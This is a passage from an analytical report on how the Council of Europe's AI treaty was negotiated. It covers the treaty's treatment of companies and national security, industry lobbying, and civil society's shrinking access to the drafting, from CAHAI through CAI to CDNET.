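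But the US did not get everything it had proposed. The opt-in that Euractiv quoted would have let a government join without doing anything about companies. Article 3(1)(b) obliges every party to address the risks of private AI and to declare how it will do so. A party can apply the treaty's principles and obligations to companies, or take "other appropriate measures". According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, these measures can be voluntary and need not include new legislation. A government that relies on companies' promises could therefore argue that it has complied. The open letter's signatories had warned of a "blank check" for companies. That overstates the final text, though perhaps not by much in countries that choose voluntary measures.

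Stoyanova, a legal scholar at Lund University, explains that the treaty's scope is limited because it binds states, so it can reach companies only through a government's duty to regulate them. The European Convention on Human Rights can similarly require a state to protect people from harm by private parties. On this reading, Article 3(1)(b) requires preventive measures, and its two options are hard to tell apart. Stoyanova also points out that the feasibility study had considered a framework convention, which sets broad principles and leaves states considerable discretion. One expected advantage was that more states would join.

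This corrects the idea that the treaty leaves companies out altogether, but it does not explain why the drafters moved away from the earlier drafts. Those drafts came from the same organisation and would also have created a treaty between states, yet they covered companies and public authorities on the same terms. Stoyanova herself concludes that the drafters lowered the level of protection. She adds that any one state's influence is difficult to document because the talks were confidential.

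How the treaty applies to companies now depends on the declaration each party makes. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, approved the draft unanimously on 18 April 2024 but regretted that it treated the public and private sectors unequally, as Agence Europe's *Parliamentary Assembly of Council of Europe votes in favour* reported. The Assembly urged member states to apply the treaty fully to companies when they ratify it, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*. The European Commission (2025) attached a draft declaration to its ratification proposal that would do this through the AI Act and other EU law.

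On national security, Article 3(2) of the treaty settles the question in paragraph 6 against the critics. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls it a "blanket exemption", though it misquotes the treaty's phrase "national security interests" as "national interests". ECNL put the exemption first among the treaty's flaws in EDRi's *Council of Europe approves AI Convention, but not many reasons to celebrate* (2024). ANSA's *Council of Europe adopts first AI treaty* (2024) reports that Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, had asked states to reconsider the exemption and the treatment of companies.

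The exemption comes with an "understanding" that national security activities comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions. Hoxtell counts this wording as a victory for civil society, but it is a small one because states already have these obligations. The exemption still frees them from the treaty's own requirements, such as those on risk management, documentation and complaints. People in Europe can take a case to the European Court of Human Rights, but the United States, Canada and Japan are not parties to the convention it enforces.

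Article 24 requires parties to report regularly on how they apply the treaty to public authorities and companies, but not on their use of the national security exemption. A government can therefore interpret national security broadly without having to explain its interpretation to the other parties.

The critics got much more of what they wanted on dual use. Under the explanatory report, the treaty covers dual-use systems whose intended use is unrelated to national security, which is close to what the observers asked for in April 2022. It also covers ordinary law enforcement, as long as national security is not at stake. However, the explanatory report is not an authoritative interpretation, so these assurances are weaker than a clause in the treaty would be.

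### How much influence did industry have?

In *Battle in Strasbourg*, Müller introduced the July 2023 statement and wrote that civil society had to counter "both narrow state interest and companies' lobbying", but gave no example of the lobbying.

In their statements about CAHAI's own work, the critics name states, not companies. Telefónica and Facebook had seats in CAHAI's working groups, but this does not prove that they had influence. If either company tried to keep the private sector out of the recommendations, it did not succeed, because the recommendations included the private sector.

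On 24 January 2024, during the deadlocked treaty meeting, three technology industry groups lobbied the US Secretary of State, Antony Blinken, to reject binding rules for private industry. The groups were the Chamber of Progress, the Developers Alliance and the Software and Information Industry Association (SIIA). SIIA's *Council of Europe AI Treaty Letter* (2024) argued that the treaty would hand American authority to "an unelected European body" while Congress was still debating its own rules. The groups also feared discrimination against American companies, noting that five of the six companies the EU had singled out under its Digital Markets Act were American and none was European. CAIDP had lobbied for the opposite, and the industry letter was a response, according to a Politico item reprinted in SIIA's *Tech Industry Coalition Urges Blinken to Resist Private Sector Carveouts*.

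The letter cannot have created the American position, because the US had presented its opt-in almost eight months earlier. At most, it encouraged officials to keep that position. Companies may have influenced officials before the letter, but this is an inference from shared interests, and the limits of US law that Hoxtell describes could also explain the position.

Companies kept a low profile in Strasbourg. Hoxtell's interviewees said that business representatives realised early that the treaty would create no new direct obligations for them. They mainly wanted a narrow definition of AI and consistency with existing rules. Their attendance at plenary meetings fell considerably after July 2023, when the drafters published the version that no longer regulated companies directly.

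## Who could take part: from CAHAI's open meetings to a closed drafting group

Civil society groups had better access to CAHAI than to the treaty negotiations that followed. Some helped write CAHAI's texts. From January 2023 they could comment on drafts of the treaty but could not attend the meetings where governments wrote it.

### Seats and speaking rights in CAHAI

Each member state had one vote in CAHAI. The Council of Europe's terms of reference, *Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI)* (2019), allowed three kinds of observers to attend without a vote: the European Network of National Human Rights Institutions, the Council's partner internet companies, and relevant civil society, private sector and academic organisations. Observers could speak but paid their own expenses, while the Council covered those of one delegate from each member state.

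The Council of Europe's *CAHAI Composition* (2021) lists 129 representatives as of April 2021. Member states account for 47 of them, internet companies for 26, and human rights groups, other civil society bodies and academic institutions for 17. The remaining 39 came from observer states, international organisations and the Council's own bodies. The figures for companies and civil society are rough, because the 26 "companies" include one telecoms association twice and non-profit bodies such as the Internet Society, while the 17 include the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), a business organisation. Even after correcting for this, industry had more observers than civil society. The list also confirms that CAIDP was an observer by then. Global Partners Digital does not appear, though it may have joined later.

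Observers could contribute most in the working groups. In the policy group, Homo Digitalis helped draft three chapters of the feasibility study, on the opportunities and risks for human rights, the main features of a legal framework, and the final recommendations.

The outreach group had 13 representatives of member states and 10 participants and observers, according to the Council of Europe's *Draft Progress Report* (2020). Francesca Fanucci of ECNL, who represented the Conference of INGOs, coordinated one of its two subgroups and prepared the first list of international organisations to consult. ECNL therefore helped decide whom CAHAI should consult, and a few months later it advised organisations on how to answer the public consultation.

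According to the participant list in the Council of Europe's *Abridged Report* (2021), the industry side held three of the outreach group's seats in June 2021. These belonged to Telefónica; RIPE NCC, which allocates internet addresses; and the International Communications Consultancy Organisation, a trade body for public relations firms. AlgorithmWatch, Access Now and Homo Digitalis had no seats in the group.

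Business had a larger presence than the number of company seats suggests, because some government delegates also held industry posts. Andrey Neznamov, who co-chaired the outreach group for Russia, was an executive director at Sberbank, a Russian bank, as well as a researcher at the Russian Academy of Sciences. The Czech delegate sat on the board of a regional chapter of a technology trade body. But the outreach group organised consultations and did not write the recommendations, so these seats gave business little direct control over them.

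### Praise for CAHAI, and its limit

In their December 2021 statement, AlgorithmWatch and the three other signatories praised the Council of Europe for enabling "some civil society organisations to participate meaningfully". They did not explain who had been unable to do so, but they asked for a negotiation in which vulnerable groups could take part and governments would consult them. None of the 17 organisations on the April 2021 list mainly represents migrants, disabled people or ethnic minorities. Official bodies for equality and children's rights attended, but they are not a substitute for organisations that such people run themselves.

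The public also saw less than the observers did. The Possible Elements paper stayed restricted until ministers had examined it. The signatories criticised the outcome the day after CAHAI's last session, when the public could not yet compare their criticism with the text.

In a joint statement on 4 April 2022, five observers, including AlgorithmWatch, asked CAI to continue "in the spirit" of CAHAI. Their other three demands concerned national security, dual use and existing human rights law. They also warned that hybrid meetings would create a power imbalance if civil society observers could not attend in person. Observers had the same right to speak as everyone else, but those attending online could not join the corridor conversations where delegates often settle the wording of a treaty.

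### How CAI closed the drafting

CAI restricted participation much more than the observers had feared. In January 2023 it confirmed that only "potential Parties" to the treaty, meaning states and the EU, could join the group that would draft it.

Accounts differ on when CAI first took this decision. The Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023) on the September 2022 session states that the committee set up the drafting group there. According to ICC's *Third Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2023), an account by a business observer, the United States proposed the group in September with support from Canada and the United Kingdom, but the committee never formally approved it. The ICC account adds that the minutes then presented the group as approved.

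Euractiv reported the same and cited anonymous sources who said the United States had pressured the secretariat, which wanted the US to sign the treaty. Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* quotes that report.

The Council of Europe (2022) separately published the official list of decisions from September, which also includes the drafting group. This makes it unlikely that the secretariat added the decision only when it wrote the full minutes, but it does not prove that the delegations had agreed, because the secretariat normally prepares such lists too.

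Under the Council of Europe's *Resolution CM/Res(2021)3 on intergovernmental committees and subordinate bodies* (2021), a committee reconsiders a decision only if two thirds of the votes cast favour doing so, while an open procedural question needs only a simple majority. Opponents of the closed group therefore needed more support to change it once the minutes recorded it as settled.

Six observers wrote to CAI's chair, the Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider, before the January meeting, asking to join the drafting group or at least to observe it. They were AlgorithmWatch, the Conference of INGOs, Homo Digitalis, CAIDP, Fair Trials and the Istanbul Bar Association. At the meeting, they again asked to observe the group. Four member states supported closer observation, according to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023) on the January session. ICC names Slovenia and Austria among the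 receptive states. But after the United Kingdom and the EU spoke for keeping the decision, the other delegations agreed.

Governments gave few reasons for closing the drafting group. In September some had said that they preferred a smaller group and wanted to publish a description of the draft only after agreeing on its main elements. According to Euractiv, the United States wanted "to avoid countries' positions becoming public". This is a common concern in diplomacy because a government can abandon a position more easily if nobody at home knows about it, but secrecy also prevents voters from finding out what their government asked for.

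The rule excluded companies as well as NGOs. Meta and Microsoft attended the January plenary but could not join the drafting group. Neither could the Conference of INGOs, although it is an institution of the Council of Europe. The United States and Canada could help draft the treaty because they might join it, even though they had no vote in CAI.

### What access observers kept

Observers could still attend CAI's plenary sessions, as AlgorithmWatch's *Civil society observers call for an effective Council of Europe Convention* explains. Schneider proposed a cycle for the rest of the work, which the committee endorsed:

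1. Before each meeting of the drafting group, a plenary would discuss the text, and observers could comment and propose wording.
2. The drafting group would meet in private.
3. Within a few days, everyone in the plenary would receive the new text with the reasons for the changes.
4. Observers could comment again until and during the next plenary.

The procedure that CAI endorsed provided for the organisations to see the final text before the plenary adopted it, which gave them more than a chance to react to a finished treaty. Biometric Update's *NGOs critical of biometrics technology excluded from process*, which relied on Euractiv, reported that they would not see the text until after its adoption.

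Its value depended on whether observers were given enough time to read each draft and whether a government would sponsor their proposals. In January, Schneider had to apologise because the secretariat had finished the revised text only the week before. Under the committee's rules, an observer's proposal can go to a vote only if a member sponsors it.

At the meeting that confirmed observers' exclusion from the drafting, CAI admitted four more observers: BEUC, Digitale Gesellschaft Switzerland, the equality network Equinet, and the World Federalist Movement.

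### The "black box" objection and the reply

In Verfassungsblog's *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy* (2023), Merve Hickok, Marc Rotenberg and Karine Caunes, all from CAIDP, criticized the decision to close the drafting. They argued that transparency in AI policy means people should be able to examine how an automated system reached a decision and also follow how governments make the rules for such systems. CAHAI had insisted on transparency for automated decisions. In their view, CAI was now abandoning transparency in rule-making and breaching its own terms of reference.

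One of two explanations Hickok, Rotenberg and Caunes offered was that the Council had followed the precedent of its cybercrime treaty, which served police cooperation. They argued that it should have followed the recent revision of its data protection treaty, in which civil society took part. The comparison is useful, though they wrongly placed the drafting of the cybercrime treaty after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Experts had begun drafting it in 1997, and only its adoption and signature came after the attacks.

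The other explanation was the EU's AI Act. They wrote that because the Commission wanted the two texts to match, many governments were sending internal market officials instead of the human rights experts they would usually send to Strasbourg. If so, the observers, who had human rights expertise, lost access just when the government delegations had less of it than usual.

Schneider replied to the observers' complaints at the January meeting. He said openness was important to the Council of Europe but did not require every step of a negotiation to be open to everyone. He described CAHAI as the first stage of a single process, in which civil society, academics and industry had been extensively involved. The first draft of the treaty drew on CAHAI's work, and the revised draft also reflected observers' comments. According to the Council of Europe, he concluded that the new procedure was inclusive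 and transparent while respecting established practice between governments.

Schneider's reply is a good answer to the claim that civil society had been shut out of the treaty altogether. Observers received each new draft with reasons, so "black box" is too strong. But the reply does not deal well with the request to watch in silence, because silent observers would not have slowed the drafting or taken a government's place. The minutes do not show him using the stronger argument against admitting them, attributed to the United States, that governments wanted to keep their positions private.

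Statewatch published the first draft along with comments that governments, companies and NGOs had submitted by September 2022, so readers can compare their opening positions. Because the drafting group was closed, there is still no such record of the bargaining that followed.

### Why the critics began to defend CAHAI's paper

On 28 January 2023, seven observers published a statement, hosted by Access Now, on the treaty. They noted that they were "not part of the drafting group" but did not repeat the demand to join it. Instead, they asked the governments for specific content, first that CAHAI's Possible Elements paper should provide "the baseline for subsequent text to strengthen the protection of human rights".

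This looks like a reversal. In April 2022, five of the seven had said that CAHAI's recommendations "fall short" of what human rights require. But four of those five had already become more positive about CAHAI's work by the autumn, when they protested against the EU's delay. In the version of the protest on CAIDP's website, they credited CAHAI with "many of the legal elements that are necessary" for a comprehensive treaty.

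The two positions are compatible because a baseline is a minimum. In the same statement, the signatories also asked for protections that CAHAI had not recommended, including coverage of national security. In April 2022 they had compared CAHAI's paper with the treaty they wanted, but by January 2023 they were comparing it with whatever governments might write without them.

They also risked getting a weaker treaty than CAHAI had proposed. The chair's first draft followed most of CAHAI's ideas, according to the Council of Europe, and went further on bans, defining "potentially prohibited" practices such as certain kinds of emotion recognition and social scoring. But some delegations, particularly from outside Europe, wanted to settle the general direction before discussing the details, and some thought the treaty should concentrate on the public sector. CAHAI's paper was the last text that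 all the member states had adopted with observers present, which made it the best available defence against a weaker treaty, but it did not prevent the retreat on companies in July 2023.

Access Now and the other signatories also cited a judgment on the transparency of committees, delivered that week by the EU's highest judicial institution. They probably meant *De Capitani v Council*, in which the EU's General Court ruled on public access to documents from working groups that prepare legislation. As they acknowledged, the judgment did not bind the Council of Europe. Because it concerned access to documents, it gave stronger support for publishing the drafts than for admitting civil society groups to the drafting meetings.

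### Observers since 2026

CAI's mandate ended in 2025, and the Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies (CDNET) succeeded it. CDNET's rules for observers, in the Council of Europe's *Terms of reference of the Steering Committee* (2025), are similar to CAI's. Observers may attend, speak and receive documents on the same basis as members, but they have no vote and pay their own costs. Unlike CAI's terms, CDNET's do not list partner internet companies among the observers.

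CDNET admitted 34 organisations at its first meeting in April 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *Draft Meeting Report* (2026). They include AlgorithmWatch's Swiss branch, CAIDP, Global Partners Digital and Homo Digitalis, as well as the ICC, which represents business. Neither Access Now nor any large technology company is among them. The Conference of INGOs may attend without applying.

Admission normally requires a unanimous decision, so a single government can block an applicant. Turkey objected to admitting the International Network Against Cyber Hate, and the committee at first accepted the objection. The Netherlands had the case reopened the next day, but the delegations could not agree on whether to refer it to the Committee of Ministers and postponed that question to a written procedure in June.

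CDNET must also help to strengthen "meaningful engagement" with civil society where relevant. Its terms refer to the Council of Europe's *Guidance Note on Civil Society Participation in the Intergovernmental Work* (2024), which advises committees to include civil society throughout the development of a legal instrument "where appropriate", a qualification that would allow another closed drafting group. The guidance also invites governments to consider including civil society representatives in their own delegations, which could get a few of them into such a group, but only at a government's invitation. CDNET is mainly working on HUDERIA guidance and is not negotiating a treaty, so it has not had to apply this advice to treaty drafting.

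Formal access is of little use to organisations that cannot afford to take part. Michael O'Flaherty, the Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights, consulted civil society organisations on AI on 6 and 7 November 2025. According to a Council of Europe announcement in March 2026, participants warned that a surge in lobbying by technology companies, combined with a severe funding crisis for civil society, was creating a dangerous imbalance. They had an obvious interest in making that case, and the announcement gives no figures for either trend. O'Flaherty nevertheless accepted their argument and called for "meaningful, funded participation" in decisions on AI.

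CDNET lets observers attend online but offers them no funding. Attending online saves them the journey to Strasbourg, but it can also leave them taking part remotely while government delegates talk in person, an imbalance that observers had warned about in April 2022.
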